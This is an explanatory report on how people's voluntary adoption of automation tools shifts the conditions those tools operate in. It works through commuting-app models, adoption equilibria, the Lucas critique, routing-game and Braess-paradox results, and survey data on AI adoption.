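# Distribution shift caused by people's voluntary adoption of automation

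## What changes in a system when people choose to automate?

Distribution shift from voluntary adoption is a change in an automated tool's working conditions caused by people's own decisions to use it. A navigation app, a trading program or an AI model that screens job applications operates within a larger system of roads, markets or employers. Developers test the tool in that system as it exists at the time. If the tool works well, people adopt it, and the traffic, prices or applications it handles no longer resemble those in the tests. This can happen even if nobody has made a mistake and the tool itself hasn't changed. Traffic engineers, economists and machine-learning researchers have all studied the problem under different names. It matters most for safety, because the evidence that a tool is safe usually dates from before it was widely used.

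### Operating conditions and distribution shift

A tool's operating conditions are the probability distribution of situations it is used in, including how the people and machines around it behave. This distribution can be pictured as a list of situations and how often each occurs. For a car's lane-keeping system, the list would include wet roads, faded markings, cyclists and nearby cars that brake hard. The frequencies matter as much as the situations, because a system that can handle one hard-braking car an hour may not be able to handle one a minute.

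Vehicle regulators use a related idea, the "operational design domain", which means the conditions in which a manufacturer intends an automated vehicle to operate. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules require manufacturers to demonstrate safety before release and monitor performance afterwards. The draft also required them to describe the operational design domain. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the description must cover geographic limits, road types, weather, lighting, other road users and traffic context. The domain defines where the vehicle may drive, but not how often each situation occurs. WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), which proposes new wording for the rules' passage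 on safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough), notes that the domain also contains no definition of traffic behaviour. The way traffic moves in a city could therefore change completely without taking the city outside the declared domain of any automated car on its streets.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions for which developers built or tested a system and those it meets in use. For a program that predicts an outcome $y$ from inputs $x$, it means that

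$$P_{\text{test}}(x, y) \neq P_{\text{use}}(x, y).$$

Sometimes only the inputs change. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. In other cases the inputs look the same but their relationship to the outcome has changed, which is harder to notice because checking the inputs alone won't reveal it. Neither kind of change is necessarily a failure. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the importance of a change depends on which features changed and how robust the system is to them, and a change confined to rare but consequential cases can matter even if average performance holds steady.

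The adoption share, $a$, is the fraction of people, vehicles, firms or devices in a system that use the automation. Traffic researchers call it the penetration rate. Adopters are people who have chosen to use the automation, and non-adopters are everyone else in the system.

### Where shifts come from

Many distribution shifts are not caused by the automated tool. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a hypothetical crash-prediction program that is trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) mentions holiday patterns, logistics disruptions and service outages. Snow falls whether or not anyone installs the program, so records of earlier winters give some indication of what to expect.

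An attacker, such as someone who writes messages to get past a spam filter, changes the conditions on purpose to make the tool fail. The developer can at least assume this motive and test against the worst that such a person might do. Milder cases are closer to ordinary self-interest. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a patient who knows that a hospital's model directs extra follow-up care to people it rates as high-risk, and who exaggerates symptoms to get that care. The patient is not trying to make the model fail, but the effect on its inputs may be much the same as in an attack.

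Endogenous shift is distribution shift caused by a system's own deployment and people's responses to it, so it would not have happened if nobody had deployed the system. Fybish and Susnjak illustrate the distinction with hospital examples. An ageing population changes the mix of patients whatever software the hospital runs, while a tool for sorting patients by urgency may itself change who turns up. A model that predicts readmissions can also make its own predictions wrong. If its warnings prompt staff to intervene in time, patients with high-risk records stop coming back, and the link between record and outcome no longer holds.

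Real shifts are rarely purely endogenous or purely exogenous. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) treats the data at any moment as a weighted mixture of one part that responds to the deployed model and another that changes for other reasons. Traffic in the year after an app's release, for example, reflects the app, the price of fuel and the weather, and the traffic counts are not labelled by cause. Terminology also varies. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) uses "endogenous drift" for any change in how one variable affects another inside a causal model, whatever caused it. A new road surface that changed how speed affects braking distance would count as endogenous drift under that definition, but not as an endogenous shift in the sense defined above.

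### What free choice adds

A shift can be endogenous even when people have no choice about adoption. If a hospital starts using a new triage tool on every patient from the first of the month, patients may well change their behavior in response, but the hospital knows that every patient is included and when that began. When people are free to adopt a tool, the designer does not decide how many adopt it, who they are, when they start, or what they use it for.

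Comma sells a kit that adds hands-free driving to older cars, and more than 30,000 vehicles now have it. The US road-safety regulator is investigating the kit after five crashes that killed three people, according to TechRadar's *The NHTSA investigates Comma’s self-driving kit after a string of crashes*. Whatever caused the crashes, carmakers did not decide how many of their older cars would have the kit or who would drive them.

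The effect of automation on a system depends on who adopts it as well as how many people do. If a fifth of drivers adopt it, they might be long-distance commuters who all drive at eight in the morning or retired people who drive at noon, and the roads would look quite different in the two cases. The effect also depends on when adopters turn the automation on. In a 1997 review of research on people and automation, Parasuraman and Riley defined "use" as the voluntary activation or disengagement of automation by its operator. They found that trust, mental workload and perceived risk all influence that decision, but the factors interact and individuals differ so much that use is difficult to predict. So the share of cars with a system switched on can change from one minute to the next while the share of cars fitted with it stays the same.

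Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) reports a survey in which motorists' misuse of driver assistance and distraction by in-car features ranked ahead of mechanical problems as dangers on the road. Even if a developer tests the intended use thoroughly, drivers may use the system in ways the tests didn't cover.

### A commuting example

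Suppose a city's commuters can install a route app that finds shortcuts. When a share $a$ of them have adopted it, a trip takes

$$\text{adopters: } 30 + 10a \text{ minutes}, \qquad \text{non-adopters: } 35 + 10a \text{ minutes}.$$

The numbers are invented for easy arithmetic. Before the app arrives, $a = 0$ and everyone takes 35 minutes. The term $10a$ is a spillover, the effect of one person's adoption on others in the system. For example, the shortcuts might rejoin the main road at junctions all drivers share, so every diverted car slows everyone down a little.

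An adopter gets to work 5 minutes sooner than a non-adopter, whatever the value of $a$. So each commuter adopts, $a$ rises to 1, and every trip takes 40 minutes instead of the original 35. A commuter who then deletes the app would take 45 minutes.

| Adoption share | Adopter's trip | Non-adopter's trip | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 (the first to adopt) | 35 | 35 |
| 0.25 | 32.5 | 37.5 | 36.25 |
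| 0.5 | 35 | 40 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 40 | 45 (a lone hold-out) | 40 |

The average rises as $35 + 5a$. In a city of $N$ commuters, one more adopter raises $a$ by $1/N$, which adds $10/N$ minutes to each of $N$ trips. This creates 10 minutes of total delay, while the adopter saves 5 minutes. Once half the city has the app, adopters' trips take 35 minutes again, and beyond that point even adopters are worse off than if the app had never existed.

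Suppose the developer had run a trial with 1 percent of commuters. Adopters would have averaged 30.1 minutes and everyone else 35.1. The 5-minute saving is correct, and a trial at any other adoption share would produce the same figure. But it would be wrong to conclude that trips will take about 30 minutes once everyone has the app, and a more precise trial would not reveal the error.

Thomas Schelling (1973) analyzed the general form of this situation in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* and called it a uniform multiperson prisoner's dilemma. Everyone faces the same either-or choice. One option is better for the individual whatever the others do, yet each person is better off the more others refuse it. Schelling's key quantity is $k$, the smallest group whose members gain by refusing together, compared with a world in which nobody refuses. In the commuting example,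 everyone travels for 40 minutes if they all use the app. If a fraction $r$ of commuters does without it, those commuters travel for $45 - 10r$ minutes, which is less than 40 only when $r$ is more than one half. A pact to abstain therefore needs more than half the commuters, and even then each member could save 5 minutes by breaking it.

The spillover in this example is harmful by assumption, but a different tool might have a helpful one. With $-10a$ in place of $+10a$, universal adoption would cut every trip to 20 minutes. Real navigation apps need not follow either formula. Krueger and colleagues likewise note that the shifts an algorithm causes in its own inputs need not be harmful. A device that warns drivers of imminent collisions is meant to prevent crashes, and preventing them changes the conditions it works in.

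### Four channels

Adoption can change operating conditions through four channels.

1. The mix of behaviour changes, because automated agents brake, bid or schedule differently from the people they replace.
2. Action becomes synchronised, because many copies of one tool respond to the same signal in the same way and at the same time.
3. The volume of activity changes, because people do more of whatever the tool has made cheaper or easier.
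4. People adapt, adopters and non-adopters alike, by changing their skills, their attention or how they act around the machines.

The $10a$ in the commuting example could represent more than one of these. The app may send everyone down the same shortcut, which would be a case of synchronised action. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) mentions traffic forecasts that defeat themselves in this way, when drivers all switch to the road that was predicted to be quiet. Easier trips may also lead people to make more of them. The Trilateral Working Group on Automation in Road Transportation (2018) lists extra travel, and the congestion it would bring, as a significant concern in its framework for assessing automated vehicles. The formula is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Spreading drivers over several routes helps with the crowded shortcut but does little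 about the additional trips.

Adaptation is the easiest channel to overlook because it can involve people who never used the tool. *Impacts of connected and automated vehicles*, from CEDR, the association of European road directors, points out that the vehicle models in traffic simulations are based on human driving behaviour, which might change when drivers meet automated vehicles. In survey results summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a tracker of vehicle regulation, 64.0 percent of drivers agreed that they would change lanes to keep away from an automated vehicle and 78.1 percent of cyclists agreed that they would slow down, while 72.3 percent of pedestrians hesitated on seeing one. Survey answers are weak evidence of what people do in traffic, but if even a fraction of those lane changes happen, traffic recordings made before automated vehicles arrived will not include them. Among adopters,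 the change tends to be slower. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes a vicious cycle in which people who rely on automation lose the skills they would need to take over from it.

### The Lucas critique

Economists ran into this problem long before anyone automated a car. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it was meant to predict. The best-known version is in Robert Lucas's 1976 paper *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, which criticized how governments used statistical models to choose policies.

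Those models had the form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t),$$

where $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ stands for policy settings and other outside forces, $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and $\theta$ is a set of numbers estimated from past data, such as how much of an extra dollar households spend. To compare two policies, an economist put different values of $x$ into the model and left $\theta$ alone. Lucas objected that $\theta$ is a summary of decisions by households and firms, and that those decisions depend on what households and firms expect policy to be. Change the policy and they decide differently, so $\theta$ moves too. In the essay's own words, "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models."

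Lucas gives the example of a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. The standard estimates treated the credit as permanent, but governments offered such credits to revive a weak economy, and a firm that expects a credit to lapse has a reason to buy sooner. Assuming a 14 percent cost of capital and 15 percent annual depreciation, Lucas calculated that a frequent but always short-lived credit could have about seven times the effect on investment of a permanent one. For a credit that was typically off for five years and on for one, the ratio was about 4.5. These figures were rough. They came from a model in which firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas expected a more realistic treatment of delays to lower the second somewhat.

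The models Lucas criticized forecast the next few quarters well, partly because forecasters kept adjusting them to recent errors. His complaint was that this success is no evidence about what a new policy would do. The commuting trial has the same defect. Its figures of 30.1 and 35.1 minutes are accurate, but anyone who applies them to a city where everyone has the app is treating as fixed something that adoption changes.

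The critique shows that estimated relationships can change when people respond, but not how much they change in a given case. More than twenty years after it appeared, *Are Deep Parameters Stable?*, a 1999 paper from the Boston Fed, remarked that economists had put relatively little effort into testing its empirical importance. The same uncertainty applies to automation, where machine-learning researchers have since studied the problem under the name "performative prediction".

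Lucas argued that if a government follows a stable rule that people understand, their responses become more predictable, and economists can try to estimate how $\theta$ varies with the rule. Such estimates are harder to make for voluntary adoption, because no authority sets the adoption share or announces it in advance. The share results from people's choices, and each choice may depend on how many others have already adopted.

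## How do people decide to adopt, and where does adoption settle?

The simplest assumption is that people use a tool when it leaves them better off and drop it when it doesn't. Let $g(a)$ be the adopter's advantage when the adoption share is $a$. For the commuters with the route app, $g(a)$ is a non-adopter's trip time minus an adopter's. Adoption rises while $g(a)$ is positive and falls while it is negative. It settles at a share where nobody would gain by adopting or dropping the tool, which economists call an equilibrium adoption rate. That share can be 0 if the first adopter would gain nothing, 1 if the last non-adopter would gain by adopting, or any value in between at which $g(a) = 0$.

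In the original commuting example, the advantage was 5 minutes no matter what share of people had adopted, so adoption could settle only when everyone had. But for many tools, the advantage depends on how many other people have adopted. Adoption tends to settle at a predictable level if the advantage shrinks as more people adopt. If the advantage grows instead, there may be several levels where adoption can settle, and it can jump from one to another.

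### When the advantage shrinks with use

Suppose the app's shortcuts run through narrow back streets that only adopters use. The back streets slow down as more adopters arrive, while the main road stays as it was:

$$\text{adopters: } 30 + 10a \text{ minutes}, \qquad \text{non-adopters: } 35 \text{ minutes}, \qquad g(a) = 5 - 10a.$$

The first adopters save almost 5 minutes. At 25 percent adoption the saving falls to 2.5 minutes, and at 50 percent it disappears. If adoption overshoots to 60 percent, adopters take 36 minutes, a minute longer than everyone else, and some of them delete the app. So adoption settles at 50 percent, and every trip takes 35 minutes, as it did before the app existed.

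The average trip would be shorter with fewer users. It takes $35 - 5a + 10a^2$ minutes, which reaches its minimum of about 34.4 at 25 percent adoption. Adoption goes past that point because, as in the original example, commuters don't count the delay they cause others.

A trial with 1 percent of commuters would show a saving of 4.9 minutes. Unlike in the original example, a second trial with 20 percent would show a different saving, 3 minutes. A developer could use the two results to make a fair guess at where adoption would settle.

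*Value of Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar, 2018) proves a general version of this result for road networks. In the model, the state of the network is uncertain because there may be an accident somewhere. Several traffic information services each send their own subscribers a signal about the state, and the signal may be wrong. Every road gets slower as it fills, and drivers take the route with the shortest expected travel time, given their signal and what they know about how other drivers will behave.

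Wu and colleagues define the relative value of one service over another as the difference between their subscribers' expected travel times. They show that as drivers move from one service to the other, the relative value of the service they are joining never rises. All subscribers to a service receive the same signal and act on it in the same way, so the more of them there are, the more they slow each other down. This effect can outweigh an advantage in accuracy. In one example, a service reports the state correctly 80 percent of the time and its rival only 60 percent, yet once the more accurate service has enough subscribers, their trips are slower than those of the rival's subscribers. Drivers with no information never do better than subscribers, however many subscribers there are.

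The paper's simplest example has two parallel roads. Road 1 has an accident with probability 0.2. If $x$ is the fraction of all traffic on a road, a trip costs $20 + x$ on road 1 normally, $20 + 3x$ on road 1 after an accident, and $20 + 2x$ on road 2. A share $a$ of drivers knows whether there has been an accident, and everyone else knows only the odds. The equilibrium formulas then give the informed drivers an advantage of

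$$g(a) \approx 0.188 - 0.706a \quad \text{up to } a = 4/15, \qquad g(a) = 0 \quad \text{beyond it}.$$

When fewer than 4/15 of drivers (about 27 percent) are informed, all of them avoid road 1 after an accident and find room on road 2. At that share, enough drivers respond to the news to make the two roads equally slow, whether or not there has been an accident, so additional informed drivers can't use the news to find a faster road.

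Since the advantage is zero from 27 percent upwards, every adoption rate from 27 to 100 percent is an equilibrium, and the model doesn't predict which one will occur. But the traffic on each road is the same throughout that range, so in this model a developer could learn what traffic would look like at full adoption by measuring it at 30 percent. This result depends on informed drivers splitting between the two roads in the right proportions. An app that sent all its users down the same road would keep changing the traffic as adoption rose well past 27 percent.

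### What adoption minimises

To prove these results, Wu and colleagues use a potential function, a single number that falls whenever a driver switches to a faster route. It is

$$\Phi = \sum_{s,t} \pi(s,t) \sum_{e} \int_0^{w_e(t)} c_e^s(z)\, dz,$$

where $e$ is a stretch of road, $s$ is the state of the network, $t$ is the set of signals sent, and $\pi(s,t)$ is the probability of that combination. The traffic on the road is $w_e(t)$, and $c_e^s(z)$ is the travel time when the traffic is $z$. To picture the integral, imagine filling an empty road one car at a time, writing down each driver's travel time at the moment of joining, and adding up the list. $\Phi$ is the sum of these lists over all roads, averaged over states and signals.

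When a few drivers move from a slow route to a faster one, $\Phi$ falls by the number of drivers times the expected time each one saves. If anyone can still improve their trip, $\Phi$ can still fall, so drivers stop switching routes only when $\Phi$ is as low as it can go. The same reasoning applies to the choice of service. Each division of drivers among the services has a lowest $\Phi$ that they can reach by choosing routes, and this minimum falls when drivers move to a service with shorter trips. The equilibrium adoption rates are therefore exactly the ones that make this minimum smallest.

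Wu and colleagues also show that the minimum is a convex function of the adoption shares, so it has only one low region where adoption can settle. That region may be a flat stretch rather than a single point, as it is between 27 and 100 percent in the two-road example.

In the back-street example, the potential function is

$$\int_0^a (30 + 10z)\, dz + 35(1 - a) = 35 - 5a + 5a^2,$$

which is lowest at 50 percent, where adoption settles. It differs from the average trip time, $35 - 5a + 10a^2$, only in the last term. The integral counts each driver's own travel time on joining a road but leaves out the delay that driver causes for those already on it. Free choice does minimise something, but not the time people spend travelling.

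*Effects of Information Heterogeneity in Bayesian Congestion Games* (Liu, Amin and Schwartz, 2016) also finds a gap between the two, in an earlier model with one accident-prone road and one reliable but slower alternative. As the share of informed drivers grows, their advantage falls to zero at one threshold, and the average trip stops improving at a second threshold, which is equal to or lower than the first. When it is lower, an uninformed driver who gets the information at a share between the two thresholds gains but makes the average trip worse. In the two-road example above, both thresholds are at 27 percent, so the gap is not inevitable.

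Both models are static, so they show where adoption could settle but not how long that would take. Liu and colleagues note that their model also can't represent the oscillations that may occur when drivers misjudge how others will react to the same news.

### When the advantage grows with use

A shared scheduling assistant is of little use to someone whose colleagues all keep paper diaries. Once most of them use it, anyone who doesn't makes scheduling harder for the rest. People may also adopt a tool because they see others using it, or because training and support improve as it spreads. Firms may fear falling behind rivals that have adopted, though researchers disagree about how much competition pushes firms to adopt.

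The standard model of this kind of choice comes from Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions*. Each person chooses between two options and weighs private reasons against a desire to do what others do. In terms of adoption, a person adopts if

$$c + sa + \varepsilon > 0.$$

Here $c$ is the tool's basic appeal, $s$ is the strength of the social effect, and $\varepsilon$ is a personal taste that varies from one person to the next. If tastes follow the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one, the share of people who adopt is $1/(1 + e^{-(c + sa)})$. For adoption to rest, this has to equal the share that people were responding to in the first place:

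$$a = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c + sa)}}.$$

Brock and Durlauf write this condition with the options coded as $-1$ and $+1$, so the average choice $m$ satisfies $m = \tanh(\beta h + \beta J m)$. Here $h$ is the private incentive, $J$ is how strongly other people's choices influence a person's own, and $\beta$ is larger when tastes vary less. Substituting $a = (1 + m)/2$ gives the equation above, with $s = 4\beta J$ and $c = 2\beta(h - J)$.

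If $s = 6$, a rise of 10 percentage points in adoption multiplies each person's odds of adopting by $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8. With $c = -3$, the equation has three solutions, at about 7, 50 and 93 percent. The middle one is unstable. If adoption is slightly above 50 percent, more people want the tool than have it, and the share rises to 93 percent. If it is slightly below, the share falls to 7 percent. Two cities with identical commuters and apps could therefore end up at 7 percent and 93 percent if one started below 50 percent and the other above.

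If the developer improves the tool so that $c$ rises to $-2.5$, the only solution left is adoption of about 96 percent. A city that had settled at 7 percent will rise to that level.

| Basic appeal, $c$ | Share who would adopt if nobody else had | Stable resting levels |
|---|---|---|
| −3.5 | 2.9% | 4% |
| −3 | 4.7% | 7% and 93% |
| −2.5 | 7.6% | 96% |

The middle column shows how small the improvement is. At $c = -3$, 4.7 percent of people would use the tool even if nobody else did, and at $c = -2.5$, 7.6 percent would. A survey taken before the new version spread, asking how much people liked it, would find a difference of about 3 percentage points.

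The jump happens because of a chain reaction. Near a resting level, each extra adopter persuades about $sa(1-a)$ more people to adopt. At 7 percent that comes to 0.4 people, so the chain dies out, and at 50 percent it comes to 1.5, so the chain grows. A resting level is stable only if

$$sa(1-a) < 1.$$

As $c$ increases from $-3$, the low resting level rises from 7 percent, reaching 21 percent when $c$ is about $-2.58$. At this tipping point, $6a(1-a)$ equals 1 and the low resting level disappears. Since $a(1-a)$ is never more than one quarter, such a jump is possible only if $s$ is greater than 4. In Brock and Durlauf's notation this condition is $\beta J > 1$, which matches their general finding that multiple equilibria require social effects above a certain strength.

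Adoption would stay high even if the improvement were reversed. If $c$ goes back to $-3$, adoption only falls from 96 to 93 percent. When $c$ falls below about $-3.42$, adoption drops sharply to about 4 percent.

The jump also wouldn't be obvious while it was starting. Suppose everyone in the city reconsiders once a month, starting from 7 percent adoption with $c = -2.5$. After nine months adoption has reached only 25 percent, with monthly gains mostly between 1 and 3 points. After another nine months it is at 89 percent, whereas extending the first nine months in a straight line would give about 43 percent.

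These results depend on $s$, and its value of 6 is an assumption. With $s = 3$, the same improvement in appeal would produce a modest, steady rise in adoption. Estimating $s$ from ordinary adoption records is difficult. People in the same office may adopt together because they do the same work or have the same manager, even if they don't influence one another.

Some tools may combine both patterns. A route app's directions could improve as more phones report their speed, until the shortcuts become crowded. Such a tool would need a minimum share of users to survive, and would stop attracting people above some higher share.

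### Early adopters are a selected group

In Brock and Durlauf's model, the 7 percent who adopt when $c = -3$ are the people with the highest values of $\varepsilon$, so their experience is a poor guide to everyone else's. The problem arises even without any social effect. If the savings from the app are spread evenly across commuters between 0 and 10 minutes, and the app is so awkward that people use it only if they save more than 9, then a tenth of commuters adopt it and save 9.5 minutes on average. When a simpler version brings in everyone else, the average saving falls to 5 minutes, even if no road has become slower.

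A small voluntary trial can mislead because its participants may differ from later users and because adoption has not yet changed traffic. If the benefit later falls, adopters' records alone may not show whether the cause is new kinds of users or slower traffic. The mix of users can also change when a developer retrains a model, since people the new model serves badly may leave and others may join.

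Business surveys show this kind of selection in the adoption of AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69 percent of firms use AI and that use is higher among younger and more productive firms. So if AI users turn out to be more productive than other firms, some of the difference probably existed before they adopted it. Use also varies by industry. In early May 2026, 39.7 percent of American businesses in the information sector used AI, compared with around 14 percent in retail (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026).

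A safety record from such firms may not carry over to a shop with four employees and nobody in charge of computers. But the record could also understate how safe the tool would be for later users. Keen early users may be more skilled than average, but they may also be more inclined to push a tool beyond its intended use.

### How fast AI tools are spreading

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks American businesses whether they have recently used AI. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, notes that 3.7 percent said yes in September 2023 and about 10 percent in late 2025. At that time the question covered only AI used to produce goods or services. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened it to any business function, and the new wording raised the figure to about 18 percent. Under that wording, the share rose from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026,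 according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tracker of the Census data.

Other measures give much higher figures. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve research note, reports a survey in which 41 percent of American workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, up 9.7 percentage points in a year. In a separate survey of executives, firms that had adopted AI employed 78 percent of the workforce. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product in September 2026. That figure comes from the payments company Ramp and, as Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026*, covers only businesses in Ramp's transaction data.

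| What the figure counts | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses using AI in any function | November 2025 | 17.3% | Kent Applied |
| US businesses using AI in any function | October 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| US workers using generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| US workforce employed by firms that use AI | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |
| Businesses in Ramp's data paying for AI | September 2026 | 55.9% | Benaich |

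Allen attributes much of the difference between the surveys to whether they count firms or workers. Large firms use AI more, and they employ most people even though most firms are small. But when *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, weights the Bureau's results by employment, the share rises only from 18 to 32 percent. The remaining 46-point gap with the executives' 78 percent probably reflects the wording of the questions and who answered them. For anyone who needs a value of $a$ for a safety assessment, the uncertainty about its present level is larger than a year's growth.

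These figures are hard to match to either kind of adoption. If the advantage of using AI shrinks as others adopt, growth should slow as adoption nears its resting level. That seemed to be happening in the summer of 2025. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, recalls a chart that the investment firm Apollo published that September, in which AI use among companies with at least 250 employees had fallen from around 14 percent to 12. But under the broader question, AI use in the same group rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to about 40 percent in October. Large companies had therefore not reached a resting level, whatever caused the earlier dip.

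If the advantage grows with use, adoption should show signs of accelerating. The Census figure rose by 3.9 points in the year to September 2025 and by 7.3 points in the eleven months from November. In proportion, though, growth slowed from 68 percent to 42 percent, and the change of wording makes either comparison doubtful. Firms have also forecast their adoption fairly well. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and Allen found that actual use by the end of June was in line with that. Such forecasts would be much harder to make in the middle of a jump like the one from 7 to 96 percent. Still, the early months of such a jump look like steady growth, and a national average could hide sudden changes within occupations or industries.

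Another, simpler explanation for steady growth is that AI models have improved and more firms have found uses for them. That would raise adoption even if no firm's decision affected any other's. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to measure how the benefit to one firm changes when its competitors or partners adopt, but these surveys record only who uses AI. The Bureau has since made its series harder to follow by changing the wording. From 19 October 2026 its question refers to "Super Intelligence or SI", a change Willison traces to an executive order.

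The figures also count light and heavy users equally. Allen reports that fewer than a third of the 41 percent of workers who used generative AI for work had used it every day in the previous week. The executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues averaged 1.5 hours of use a week. Operating conditions could therefore change much more without any new adopters if existing users start using the tools all day.

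## How does adoption change roads and power grids?

Drivers share limited road space, and everyone on a power grid depends on supply matching demand from second to second, so spillovers are hard to avoid in both systems. Navigation apps change where people drive, and cruise control changes how closely and smoothly they follow the car ahead. On the grid, automatic devices change when homes and businesses draw or supply power.

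### Navigation apps and side streets

Drivers without live traffic information tend to stay on the main road they know, even when it is jammed and navigation app users are switching to a nearly empty parallel street. Keimer, Laurent-Brouty and colleagues (2017), in *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management*, simulate this in Pasadena, near Los Angeles, with 27,500 vehicles an hour choosing between the Interstate 210 freeway and two parallel arterial roads. With no app users, most traffic stays on the freeway, although the arterials are faster. As the share of app users grows, more drivers leave the freeway, and at around 17 percent the travel times on the three routes become equal.

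This resembles the two-road example in the previous section, where informed drivers lost their advantage at 27 percent. The threshold depends on the roads and the demand, so neither figure would apply to another city. Equal travel times also don't mean traffic is flowing as well as it could. Keimer and colleagues point out that the arterials, which have traffic lights and stop signs, handle cars less efficiently than a freeway and weren't designed for this traffic. The number and behaviour of nearby vehicles may have changed a great deal for any automated system that works on those streets, such as a car's pedestrian detection, even though only a sixth of drivers use the app.

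In other places, apps concentrate traffic instead of spreading it out. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) simulated Florence, Milan and Rome using GPS data and route recommendations from leading providers. When every driver followed the recommendations, routes were up to 14 percent less diverse than when no one did. The difference from Pasadena probably comes from how traffic was distributed before drivers used the apps. An app can spread drivers out if they were crowded onto one freeway, but it can draw them onto the same few streets if habit had scattered them over many.

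The Italian simulations also show that an early trial could mislead. At low adoption, the navigation apps reduced carbon dioxide emissions. Past a certain share of users, the reduction shrank, and in some cases it disappeared or turned into an increase. This threshold differed between cities and between navigation services, so a city can't assume that another city's threshold applies to it.

A quick but narrow shortcut creates another problem, called partial demand transfer in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023). In the paper's model, a road admits only as many cars as it has capacity for, and the rest wait on the access road. The app compares travel times on the routes but leaves out the queue at the entrance. Traffic on the shortcut can therefore keep moving, and the route can keep looking attractive, while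 the queue for it grows.

In a made-up example, 5,000 cars an hour arrive at a fork where the main road can take 4,000 and the shortcut 1,500, so there is room for all of them. But if 2,000 drivers an hour choose the shortcut, its queue grows by 500 cars each hour while the main road could take another 1,000. Toso and colleagues find that a high share of app users is likely to make the network less efficient when they follow the recommendations closely.

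### The informational Braess paradox

Better information can also lengthen the trips of the people who receive it. In 1968 Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can make every trip slower, because drivers who each pick their fastest route crowd the roads that lead to it. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) studies a version in which the roads stay the same, but one group of drivers learns about more of them while nobody else's knowledge changes. The paradox occurs if that group's trips get longer.

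In one of their examples, rescaled here into minutes and thousands of drivers, a town has a bypass and a route through the centre. On the central route, drivers take road A or B to the main square, then road C or D from there. Of the 4,250 drivers, 3,250 know about B, C and the bypass, and the other 1,000 know about A, D and the bypass. Then an app shows road A to the larger group.

| Road | Minutes with $x$ thousand drivers | Before the app | After the app |
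|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5x$ | 1,000 drivers, 5 min | 1,500 drivers, 7.5 min |
| B | $7.5 + 10x$ | 750 drivers, 15 min | no drivers, 7.5 min |
| C | $13.3x$ | 750 drivers, 10 min | 1,500 drivers, 20 min |
| D | $20$ | 1,000 drivers, 20 min | no drivers, 20 min |
| Bypass | $10x$ | 2,500 drivers, 25 min | 2,750 drivers, 27.5 min |

Before the app, every trip takes 25 minutes, whether by B and C, by A and D, or by the bypass. With the app, every trip takes 27.5 minutes. App users combine A with C, which slows A down, so the smaller group leaves A for the bypass, where more than half of the app users still travel. No driver can save time by switching, because every route they know takes at least 27.5 minutes.

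The same formulas give the trip times at partial adoption. If $m$ thousand drivers in the larger group have the app, then for $m$ up to 1.5,

$$\text{adopters: } 15 + 8.33m \text{ minutes}, \qquad \text{everyone else: } 25 + 1.67m \text{ minutes}.$$

The first adopter crosses town in 15 minutes instead of 25. A trial with 50 drivers would find a saving of nearly 10 minutes. Once 1,200 people have the app, adopters' trips are back to 25 minutes, but non-adopters take 27, so there is still a reason to install it. Adopters no longer have an advantage once there are 1,500 of them, when everyone takes 27.5 minutes. The harm follows from the layout of the roads and each driver's choice of the fastest route, whereas the commuting example at the start of the report assumes that each adopter slows everyone else by a fixed amount.

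That layout determines whether the paradox is possible. Acemoglu and colleagues call a network "linearly independent" if every route from start to finish includes at least one road that no other route uses. Several such networks joined end to end form a "series of linearly independent" networks. In these networks, drivers who learn about more roads never end up with longer trips, no matter how traffic affects travel times. In every other network, the paradox occurs for some combination of travel times and differences in what drivers know.

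Two parallel roads pass the test because each is a separate route. The town above fails because the route by A and C has no road to itself. It shares A with the route by A and D, and C with the route by B and C. A computer can check a network in time proportional to its number of roads and junctions.

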